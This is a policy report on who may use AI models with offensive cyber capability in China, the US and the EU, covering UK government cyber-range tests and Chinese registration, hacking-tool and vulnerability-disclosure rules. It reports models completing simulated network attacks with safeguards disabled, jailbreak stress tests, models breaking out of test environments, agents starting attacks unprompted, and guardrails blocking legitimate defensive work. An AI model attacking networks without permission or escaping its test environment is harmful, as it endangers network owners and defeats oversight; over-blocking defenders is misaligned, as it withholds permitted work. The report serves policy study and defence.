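# Who may use AI with offensive cyber capability: access restrictions in China, the United States and the European Union

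## What offensive-capable AI is, and the ways access to it can be restricted

Offensive-capable AI is an AI model that can find flaws in software and use them to carry out attacks well enough to be useful to a real attacker. Before April 2026, no model had finished the British government's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two models had broken into a hardened one in every run that finished. Both were frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, rather than purpose-built hacking tools. People also use such models to write code, draft letters and do research, so decisions about who may use them affect many people besides security specialists. China, the United States and the European Union each have rules or practices that determine who may use these models in their own territory, some set by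 law and others by companies.

### Flaws, exploits and attacks

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security, such as a login page that skips the password check under some rare condition. An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of such a flaw. Building an exploit is usually harder than finding the flaw. Many people can notice that a program crashes on strange input, but far fewer can turn the crash into control of the machine. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day when the software's maker does not yet know about it. No update protects against a zero-day, so a working exploit for one is worth a lot of money.

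A single exploit rarely gets an attacker what they want. It gives access to one computer, often one that holds little of value, and the attacker then has to look around, reach other machines and gain wider permissions until they reach the valuable data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks.

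A modest gain in a model's skill at each step of an attack can look like a sudden leap in what it can complete, partly because the risk of failure compounds over many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and any failure ends the attempt. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 19% of the time. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 72% of the time. This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because real attackers and current models can back up and try another way.

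Defenders use these skills too. They look for flaws in the same way attackers do, but in order to repair them. Companies pay testers to break into their networks for this reason, a practice called penetration testing or red teaming. In a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the consultant Brian Williamson quotes the security expert Anne Neuberger's observation that attacking and defending a network begin with identical steps. Judging how easily someone could exploit a flaw also helps a team with a long list of known flaws fix the most dangerous ones first. In CyberScoop's *Where’s the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*, Eyal Webber Zvik of the network security company Cato Networks says the firm uses OpenAI's models to search its own code for flaws that humans missed and to help rank which to patch.

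*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attackers are also using AI attack software built for red teaming.

Offensive cyber capability is dual use, meaning that the same ability can serve attackers and defenders. A security test differs from a break-in because the network's owner has permitted it, and a model usually cannot verify that permission from the text of a request. Safeguards can therefore block defenders. Williamson writes that safety guardrails on commercial frontier models blocked defensive work by the AI library Hugging Face while it was investigating a break-in in 2026. A rule-maker who wants to stop attackers without cutting off defenders has to use a criterion other than the content of the request, such as who the user is.

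Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Neuberger expects defenders to have the advantage eventually. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers have the advantage for now because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) also treats attackers as the main beneficiaries of autonomous systems, but says AI agents could make penetration testing available to organizations that cannot afford it today. The answer matters for access restrictions because mistakenly excluding defenders does more harm when they have more to gain from a model.

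### The evidence that models have reached this level

AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through without human help, to measure whether the model can run a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

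AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it access to them. The range had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The model also failed to complete a second range that simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

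AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no weak route left by its designers for models to find, and the NCSC helped review its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline were the fastest run. The models started with a goal but no plan, and AISI observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen on any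 earlier range.

AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. Automated security software protected the network, but no security team watched it, and nobody knows whether a team would have noticed the models. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they had no login credentials but in effect started like an intruder who already has a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one from outside. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI nonetheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger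 budget or a human partner might take the same models further.

The test was easier than a real attack because it lacked defenders and provided extra starting access. It was also run with the model's safeguards switched off, which shows that a version with fewer refusals exists. Somebody decides who gets that version, and access policy is about that decision.

Tests on real software and hardware give more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates frontier models, reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. Outside the laboratory, the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. But Martin also reports the agency's view that the attackers are exploiting no new kinds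 of weakness, and that their tools offer nothing a typical attacker lacked before. On this account, AI has so far mostly changed the speed, scale, persistence and price of attacks.

The term "offensive-capable AI" has no sharp boundary, but it covers more models than OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI puts both Astra models in that category, and AISI considers its results to support the rating. A model well short of Critical can still be useful to a criminal who attacks badly defended firms, of which there are many.

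Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that any such definition is wrong to attribute offensive capability to the model alone, because it belongs to the model, the software around it and the method of evaluation together. Their pipeline, built around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, found all nine flaws planted in a test program. Without the handmade components, the same model found none that a crash could confirm and pointed to the right line of code for only two. This is a good reason to distrust any score attributed to the model alone. The argument seems weaker for the strongest models, though, because the Astra models made or repaired their own tools in AISI's test.

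### What counts as an access restriction

An access restriction is any rule or practice that determines who may use a model, or which of its abilities they may use. The definition includes practices because access is often restricted without a law, for example through a company's terms of sale or a developer's habit of waiting for officials to signal approval.

The definition excludes content rules, criminal law on misuse, and capability testing on its own. Content rules, such as a ban on insulting the head of state, govern what a model may express, regardless of who is using it. Criminal law punishes people who break into networks, with or without AI, but leaves the model available. Capability testing measures what a model can do, and it restricts access only if access depends on the result. For example, AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra,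 and publication alone did not remove anyone's access to the model.

Real arrangements combine content rules, testing and access restrictions. If a regulator blocks a chatbot's launch until its political answers are acceptable, it is using an access restriction to enforce a content rule. A country can therefore control access tightly for reasons that have little to do with hacking. Testing also becomes an access restriction when a bad score can delay a release.

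### Where access can be restricted

A company or a government can restrict access to a model at several points between the developer and the user. Suppose a developer called Ostrel has just trained a model that is good at finding software flaws.

The earliest point at which access can be restricted is the model's release. Ostrel could offer the model only to thirty firms that maintain browsers and banking software. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. A government can also act at this point by asking to examine a model before its release, as the US executive order of June 2026 does on a voluntary basis.

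A developer can also restrict access by withholding the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it up. If Ostrel sells only API access, customers send requests over the internet and the model stays on Ostrel's computers. If Ostrel publishes the weights, the model becomes open-weight, and a student abroad can download it, run it at home and retrain it to drop its refusals. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that monitoring, usage limits and access controls stop working once a developer publishes the weights. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse irreversible.

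A government may instead require approval of a service, meaning the product people use, such as a chat app, rather than the model inside it. For example, Ostrel's app might wait four months for approval in a country while a bank there that has licensed the model for its staff uses it from the first day.

Other restrictions depend on who the user is. Under an identity check, a hospital's security engineer sends Ostrel a passport scan and a letter from her employer, and gets an account that an anonymous paying customer cannot have. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes identity-verified access for the most capable systems, along with usage logs and the power to revoke access, so that an identifiable party is accountable for every session.

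Nationality restrictions work differently because vetting cannot lift them. Two engineers at one of Ostrel's customers share an office, do the same job and have passed the same background check, but only the one with the local passport may log in.

A provider can also give everyone access but limit which requests the model fulfils. Under a restriction by purpose, the model helps the hospital engineer with a flaw in the hospital's own booking system but refuses when she names another clinic's server. This relies on what she declares or what the model can infer, and people may lie about their purpose. A restriction on selected abilities avoids guessing at motives. Ostrel's public version explains a flaw and writes the repair, but will not write a working exploit for anyone. De Gregorio prefers controls on specific high-risk capabilities to restrictions on entire models, though he concedes that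 tiered access to a model with open weights would be technically hard.

Developers tend to combine these restrictions. Trusted access joins an identity check to a limit on abilities, giving vetted users cyber abilities that the provider withholds from the general public. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) places the interesting choices in this middle ground, between a model closed to all outsiders and one open to everybody. A similar term, "structured access", means use through a controlled interface where the provider can monitor and limit what happens. "Differential access", as used in *Asymmetry by Design* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is broader. It means shaping access so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers, which includes actively promoting lower-risk tools.

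Every such scheme creates a gatekeeper. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* raises the concern that gatekeepers could limit access unfairly. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* raises a related concern, that defense could come to depend on a vendor's private choices about whom to serve. At nearly all of these points, the gatekeeper can be either a company or a state, so two countries may run the same identity check but differ in who reads the passport scan.

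### The agencies, and the question

In China, the Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet and registers public AI services. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecommunications and software, including the reporting of newly found flaws. The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls.

The US Commerce Department administers export controls on most civilian and dual-use technology. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the federal government. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of a model's cyber capability in July 2026. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, advises the president on cyber policy.

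The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Riegler and colleagues note that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to act through the office to demand information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict its availability. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives advice and technical support but does not approve models.

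Officials in rival countries describe the danger in similar terms. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin notes that the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official has voiced similar concerns. This report examines whether authoritarian and democratic governments restrict the same things, for the same reasons and by the same means.

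"Authoritarian" and "democratic" here describe how a government holds power, whatever its policy on AI. An authoritarian government, in this comparison China's, faces no competitive election that could remove it and no court or press that can check it independently. A democratic government faces competitive elections and independent courts and press, and the term covers the US federal government and the EU with its member states. Two governments might restrict access by the same means for different reasons. For example, both might require users to identify themselves, one to keep out intruders and the other to trace what its citizens write. They might also respond to the same threat by different means. If both feared an attack on a power grid, one might act by decree while the other left the matter to a company's terms of service.

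## China: registration and security assessment before the public may use a service

China controls access mainly when a company opens a service to the public. Before launching a chatbot, the company has to assess it and register it with the authorities. The assessment deals mostly with what the chatbot writes about politics, social groups, business and other people's rights, and hardly covers hacking, so a model that can break into company networks could pass. The company may not have to assess a model if it never offers it to the public.

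### The rules on feeds and deepfakes

The system began with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. They cover services that use algorithms to select, rank or generate what people see online, from short videos to search results. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI rules for the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), lists the main duties. Some protect consumers. For example, a shop may not use its algorithm to charge loyal customers unreasonably different prices, and users must be able to switch personalization off. Another duty, which became the basis for regulating chatbots, applies to recommendation services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability". Their providers must file the algorithm with the authorities and carry out a security assessment.

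That phrase comes from 2018 rules on online services. The rules use it for services through which people can spread opinions or organize to act together, and give forums, blogs, chat groups and live streams as examples.

A second set of rules, on "deep synthesis" (software that generates text, voices, music, images or virtual people), took effect in January 2023. 解 and colleagues note that these rules extend the filing duty to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind somebody else's service. By the time Chinese companies were preparing chatbots for the public, regulators already had a filing system and a test for who had to use it, and they kept both.

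### Whom the Interim Measures cover

Seven Chinese national agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, effective that August. Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to offer the public in mainland China a service that produces text, images, audio, video or other content. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A laboratory that trains a model only for internal use is therefore exempt, as is a bank that runs one for its own staff.

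Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", an English translation of a phrase reused from the 2022 rules. This criterion concerns a service's influence on the public and sets no threshold for computing power, coding skill or any other measure of what the model can do. A highly capable tool that only inspects source code might therefore not meet it, even though a weak chatbot with millions of users easily does.

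Other articles of the Interim Measures add powers over services already in use. Under Article 14, a provider that finds a user breaking the law through its service must respond, for instance by warning the user, limiting functions or ending the user's access, and must report the matter. A provider could use these measures against a hacker, but only after the hacker has had access. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration notifies other bodies under Article 20 to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service, with criminal charges where the conduct is a crime.

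Chinese law calls the procedure a filing (*bei'an*). A filing is formally less than a permit, since Article 23 separately mentions administrative permits for cases where another law requires one. The difference is small for a company launching a chatbot, because it may not open the service to the public until the authorities have accepted the filing, and they can reject it.

### How a service gets registered

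Article 17 gives no sequence of reviews. The steps have grown out of administrative practice.

The company, or an outside firm it hires, first tests the training data, the model's answers and the company's safety arrangements against an official technical document, and writes a report that three responsible people in the company sign. The company sends the report to the Cyberspace Administration's office in its province, along with supporting papers such as the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Provincial officials check the papers and normally try the service themselves. If they are satisfied, they pass the file to the national office in Beijing, which reviews it with other departments and can send it back for changes. At the end, the national office issues a number and adds the service to a public list. The process commonly takes months.

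Under the "dual filing" requirement described in *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a generative AI product needs an algorithm filing with the central Cyberspace Administration and a separate generative AI filing through the provincial one. A recommendation feed with no generative function needs only the algorithm filing.

A company that builds on someone else's registered model makes a lighter filing (*dengji*) with the local office instead of repeating the full registration, because the authorities have already examined the model. For example, a travel agency could use this route if it added a trip planner to its app that sent every question to a registered model through an API. Apps already online must display the name and number of the model they use, either prominently or on the product's details page.

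The latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives 1,245 fully registered services and 955 applications with the lighter filing as of October 31, 2026. In September and October, 133 services completed registration and 224 applications completed the lighter filing, raising the totals by about 12% and 31% respectively. Approval is clearly not rare, but outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate because the figures exclude applications that officials rejected or companies abandoned.

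### What the assessment tests

The technical basis for the assessment is TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, the document sets a clear standard for the security assessment in Article 17. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, replaced it on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so compliance is formally voluntary, but a company that wants its service registered has little reason to ignore it.

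In a note to its translation of the standard, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out that the Chinese word *anquan*, used in the two texts, means both "safety" and "security". A "security assessment" under Article 17 may therefore have little to do with computer security. CSET also notes that the 2025 standard is based on the 2024 document.

TC260 lists 31 risks in five categories. Eight fall under content that violates "core socialist values", nine under discrimination, five under commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven under infringement of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The remaining two risks are inaccurate and unreliable answers in services where mistakes are especially harmful, such as medical advice.

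The assessment covers the training data first, then the model's answers. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reports that the October 2023 draft required companies to blacklist any source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or inappropriate. To test the model's answers, the company has to build three banks of questions. The main bank covers all 31 risks. The second holds questions the model should refuse. The third holds questions it should answer on sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroes, or gender and health. The third bank prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

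The 2024 document sets these minimums:

| What the assessors test | Size of question bank | Sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
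| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

Suppose a company in Hangzhou tests a new chatbot against these thresholds. Of its answers to 1,000 questions from the main bank, 912 (91.2%) are acceptable, which is enough. It refuses 12 (4%) of the 300 questions it should answer, which is low enough. But it refuses only 282 (94%) of the 300 questions it should refuse, three short of the required 285 (95%), so it fails. The company tightens its filters and tests again, and this time the chatbot refuses 288 and passes.

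Chance can decide whether a chatbot near the threshold passes. One that refuses 94% of such questions on average would still reach 285 refusals in roughly one draw out of four.

If the Hangzhou chatbot also wrote working exploits for anyone who asked, every number above would stay the same as long as the question banks contained no requests for exploits.

### How much of the test concerns hacking

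None of the 31 risks is help with cyberattacks, so the main bank doesn't have to include any questions about finding flaws or writing exploits. It must contain at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two categories and 20 for each of the others. These minimums total 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, with 400 on socialist values, 450 on discrimination and 280 on everything else. The company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

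The share of political content is harder to state because the "core socialist values" category includes subversion of the state, harm to the national image and separatism, but also terrorism, obscenity and violence, which chatbot makers in most countries try to filter too. The bank has at least 150 political questions if only the first three of these risks count as political, and 400, a fifth of the total, if the whole category does. The refusal test is weighted more heavily toward political content, since its questions have to cover only the 17 risks in the first two categories.

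A careful company could still put requests for malware under the first category, which ends with a catch-all for other content that the law prohibits. The 2024 document also instructs providers to watch for the use of generative AI to write malware or to make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no question bank or pass rate for this, so a company can comply without measuring anything. Even a test of whether a chatbot *refuses* to write malware would not measure how well the model can attack a network, which AISI's cyber ranges do measure.

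Timing is probably part of the explanation. Regulators chose the trigger in 2022 and wrote the Interim Measures in 2023, well before models could carry out whole attacks. The obvious danger from a chatbot at that time was what it might write to millions of people.

### Models that the public never uses

If registration is required only for services offered to the public, a company with a highly capable hacking model may be able to avoid registering by not offering the model to the public. The text supports this reading more strongly for some arrangements than for others.

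The clearest case for the exemption in Article 2 is a security company that trains such a model and lets only its own staff use it, which fits the wording almost exactly. Han Kun (2023) read the article the same way when the Measures came out, stressing that they cover services to the domestic public and exclude research and internal applications. China's rules on hacking tools and software flaws still apply to the company.

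The rules are less clear about sales to businesses. Suppose the security company licenses its model to ten banks, which run it on their own machines to find flaws in their own software. The banks are exempt because they use the model without offering it to the public. The security company has a good argument that ten banks are not "the public" either. But Article 22 of the Interim Measures counts companies that offer generative AI "through programmable interfaces" as service providers, so selling API access does not by itself exempt a company. Customers look more like the public if any business can sign up on a website, but the Measures set no number of customers or degree of vetting at which they count as the public.

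The deep-synthesis rules further weaken the reading. If one of the banks uses the model to run a chatbot for its customers, the security company may become a "technical supporter" under those rules and have to file its algorithm. Filing would still not involve testing whether the model can hack.

The drafters did not address how the rules apply to open-weight models. Article 22 covers services offered through programmable interfaces "and other means", but it is unclear whether that includes posting a model for download. Either way, a company that downloads the model and runs it internally is exempt. Registering the original developer's chatbot also does nothing about altered copies of the model. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a non-binding guide to AI risks, acknowledges that such copies are a problem with open models.

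The reading holds for in-house use, probably holds for a small number of business customers under contract, and is weaker for API access sold to anyone. At least under the rules on generative AI, a Chinese company could lawfully run a model with offensive cyber capability for its own purposes without any official having examined what the model can do.

### What 2026 added

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 devote Article 20 to AI. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026), a translation of a newspaper article by the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng, quotes its first paragraph, under which the state supports AI research and infrastructure, improves ethical norms and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". Zou sees this as writing into statute a balance between development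 and security that earlier regulations had already struck. The paragraph sets a general policy and gives regulators a stronger legal basis for later rules, but it does not by itself require developers to test models for hacking ability or restrict who can use them.

In July the industry ministry started work on a safety benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that a research center under the ministry was recruiting companies and experts to help build it because the center considered existing frameworks inadequate. The benchmark is to measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness, and cover 31 risks in five categories. TC260-003 also has 31 risks in five categories, so the new benchmark may well test much the same things with better tools. It would include stress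 tests against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. These tests would help against hackers only if the safeguards cover hacking.

Two days later TC260 published a draft standard for grading the risks of AI applications, and this one does mention computer systems. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), a developer or operator classifies an application by its setting, its task, and its capability and autonomy, then grades it from low to "extraordinarily major" by the likelihood and severity of harm. If the criteria give different levels, the strictest one applies. The appendix lists risks in five areas, beginning with cyber systems. An autonomous hacking agent would probably be graded near the top. But the draft grades only applications, not models on their own, and a high grade does not by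 itself determine who may use an application. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as September 13, 2027, and notes that this is unusually long. The year may be a mistake, since September 13, 2026 would be exactly 60 days after publication, a normal comment period for a Chinese draft standard.

In the framework it published in September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, TC260 warns that attackers can carry out complex operations by giving AI instructions in ordinary language, that defenses built on fixed rules may fail, and that an AI agent may start an attack on its own while pursuing a legitimate task. It also notes that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations and have broken out of test environments.

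In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report carried by China's national radio broadcaster, CNR, Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology center says that China still lacks regular specialist testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. Li Yangchun, of a state institute for internet research, describes an evaluation system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Neither mentions a test of hacking ability, although one could fit into that system.

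China had issued no domestic rule specifically for cyber-capable models by mid-October 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article on a Russian security news site, reports that developers of frontier models in China faced no compulsory check for dangerous capabilities, and that the September framework set no binding thresholds for the most powerful models. The November announcement from the Cyberspace Administration of China does not suggest a change. It highlights three newly registered services that run on phones and one that imitates human company, but none for its cyber ability.

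Developers have published little on the subject voluntarily. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only nine of those releases came with safety test results published at or before launch. Antipov adds that only three of the published documents covered cyber or biological capabilities. An outsider can therefore almost never find out from a Chinese developer how well its model attacks computer systems. Companies may well have run tests in private. The registration system requires many of them to, since a company must test a public chatbot against the 31 risks and give the results to officials, who do not publish them.

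Nobody yet knows how Beijing would treat a Chinese model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. *China's Mythos Moment*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, offers three guesses. The developer might release the model with minimal interference. The state might let ministries use it first, then trusted companies, and only later, in limited form, consumers, which the newsletter calls "Glasswing with Chinese characteristics". Or the model might stay inside laboratories and ministries, and everyone else would hear of it only through rumors. An open release as a public chatbot would require registration, which would mostly examine content. The other two would need no new law, because the exemption in Article 2 already lets a developer withhold a model from the public, and the government could tell the developer to do so.

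## China: rules on users, hacking tools and software flaws

A Chinese company that does not offer its model to the public avoids registration, but it must still follow the country's hacking laws. Those laws govern who can go online anonymously, who may supply attack tools and what people may do with a newly found software flaw. Most of them predate chatbots, but they affect who can use AI with offensive capability more directly than China's AI rules do.

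### Real names

Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law (Article 24 until the January 2026 amendments) requires companies that provide internet access, domain names, phone service, messaging or a place to publish information to obtain users' true identities at sign-up. They must refuse service to anyone who withholds this information. Article 9 of the 2023 rules on deep synthesis applies a similar duty to AI services. Providers must verify users through a phone number, an identity card number, a company registration code or the state's online identity service, and may not let unverified users publish anything. Most people verify with a phone number, which can be traced to a person because phone companies check identity documents when they sell a SIM card.

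Real-name registration identifies users without vetting them, so a hospital's security engineer and a thief with a valid phone number get accounts with the same abilities. American trusted access schemes also start with an identity check, but use it to decide who gets greater access. In China the check mainly helps the police trace an offender afterwards, which may deter a careless offender more than one who rents other people's accounts. Registration has no effect on open-weight models, which people can run without an account.

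### Programs and tools for breaking in

Article 29 of the Cybersecurity Law (formerly Article 27) bans breaking into networks, disrupting them and stealing data from them. It also bans supplying programs or tools made specifically for these purposes, and providing technical support, advertising or payment services to someone known to be doing these things. The ban on supplying tools is an access restriction because it limits who can get a tool, even if no attack has taken place. Police can detain offenders for up to 15 days even if the conduct is not a crime.

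More serious cases come under Article 285 of the Criminal Law. Its third paragraph makes it a crime to supply programs or tools specially used to enter or control computer systems illegally, or to supply any program or tool to someone the supplier knows is illegally entering or controlling such systems. The penalty is up to three years in prison in serious cases and three to seven years in the worst ones.

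China's highest court and prosecution office explained these terms in 2011. A tool counts as "specially used" if it can get around security measures to take data or control a system without authorization, or if it was designed for such purposes. A case is serious if, for example, the supplier has provided the tool 20 times or earned 5,000 yuan (about $700) from it. Five times is enough if the tool steals login details for payment or trading accounts.

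Neither article mentions AI models, and both are harder to apply to a model than to a password stealer. A company that retrains an open-weight model on exploits, removes its refusals and sells it as a break-in assistant fits the ban well. The same company could sell the original model as a coding assistant with little legal risk, because most of what the model does has nothing to do with intrusion. A version for penetration testers falls in between. It can get around security measures, which is part of the 2011 definition, but the customers are supposed to have permission. The seller therefore has a strong legal reason to find out who its customers are, whether or not any AI rule requires it.

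The provision on knowing assistance poses a greater risk to a provider that sells API access than to a developer that publishes weights. An API provider may see a customer directing the model at someone else's server, and continuing to serve that customer could then count as knowing assistance. A developer usually cannot see what people do with downloaded weights.

### The 2021 rules on software flaws

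China also regulates knowledge of security flaws. *China tightens control over cybersecurity in data crackdown* (McDonald, 2021) reports that the Cyberspace Administration and the police and industry ministries issued rules on vulnerabilities in network products in July 2021, effective that September. "Network products" includes both hardware and software.

Article 7 requires the maker of a product to report a flaw to the industry ministry's platform within two days of learning of it, a deadline usually quoted as 48 hours. The report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical features, danger and reach. The maker must also fix the flaw promptly and tell affected users how to protect themselves.

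The rules require the maker to report a flaw to the government, while Article 10 only encourages independent researchers to send their findings to official databases. McDonald described a broader duty, writing that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. The difference matters less if the maker operates in China, because the maker has two days to report the flaw to the ministry after a researcher warns it.

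Article 9 sets binding limits on what researchers may publish. They may not publish a flaw before the maker has offered a fix, unless they first assess with the maker whether they need to publish early and report to the industry and police ministries. They also may not publish details of flaws in systems that operators are using, or publish or supply tools made to exploit flaws for harmful purposes. During major national events, they need the police ministry's consent to publish any information about flaws.

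Article 9 also bars them from telling foreign organizations or individuals, other than the product's maker, about undisclosed flaws. Suppose a researcher in Chengdu finds a flaw in a German company's router. She may tell the company, but until the flaw is public she may not tell Germany's cybersecurity agency or a Dutch bank that relies on the router.

### Whether the state sees flaws first

The official purpose, set out in Article 1, is to prevent cybersecurity risks by regulating how people find, report, fix and publish flaws. Restricting publication before a fix exists serves that purpose well, because early publication helps attackers. Researchers in many countries voluntarily hold back details while the maker works on a fix. Other governments also require reports. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a first report within 24 hours if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, while China's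 reporting duty also covers flaws that no attacker has found.

Critics argue that this gives the Chinese state early knowledge of software flaws it could exploit. The ministry learns of a flaw within two days, while a fix may take weeks or months. If intelligence agencies can see the reports, they can attack before the fix arrives, and the ban on telling foreigners keeps many potential victims from protecting themselves.

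Decent evidence supports the first part of this argument, that reports reach intelligence agencies. In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how information passes from the industry ministry's platform to the national emergency response center and on to bodies tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Article 10 encourages researchers to report to official databases, one of which belongs to a testing center widely regarded as part of the Ministry of State Security.

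A case from late 2021 suggests that officials expect more than the rules require. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into many programs, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool, as the rules allow. The industry ministry still suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner in its information-sharing platform for six months, because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

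The evidence that the state uses reported flaws in attacks is weaker. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* noted that China-based groups were using more zero-days, and suggested that the reporting rules were a likely cause. The timing fits, but larger hacking budgets or better detection by the companies under attack could also explain the increase. None of this evidence traces a particular flaw from a report to an attack. The rules seem to give intelligence agencies an opportunity to use reported flaws, but how often they do so is unknown.

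### When a model finds flaws by the hundred

The drafters of the 2021 rules had in mind human researchers, who find flaws slowly. In a post of November 20, 2026, the Shanghai company MiniMax said that an unreleased research model had found and exploited more than a dozen previously unreported programming errors in code for encryption schemes submitted to American standards competitions. In one digital signature scheme, the code used the wrong kind of "and" operator, and the model used the mistake to forge signatures in under a second.

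These programs were mostly samples written to accompany a design, so they may not count as "network products". But MiniMax's next public model, M4, also found many severe flaws in open-source code in everyday use, and the 2021 rules clearly matter for those flaws.

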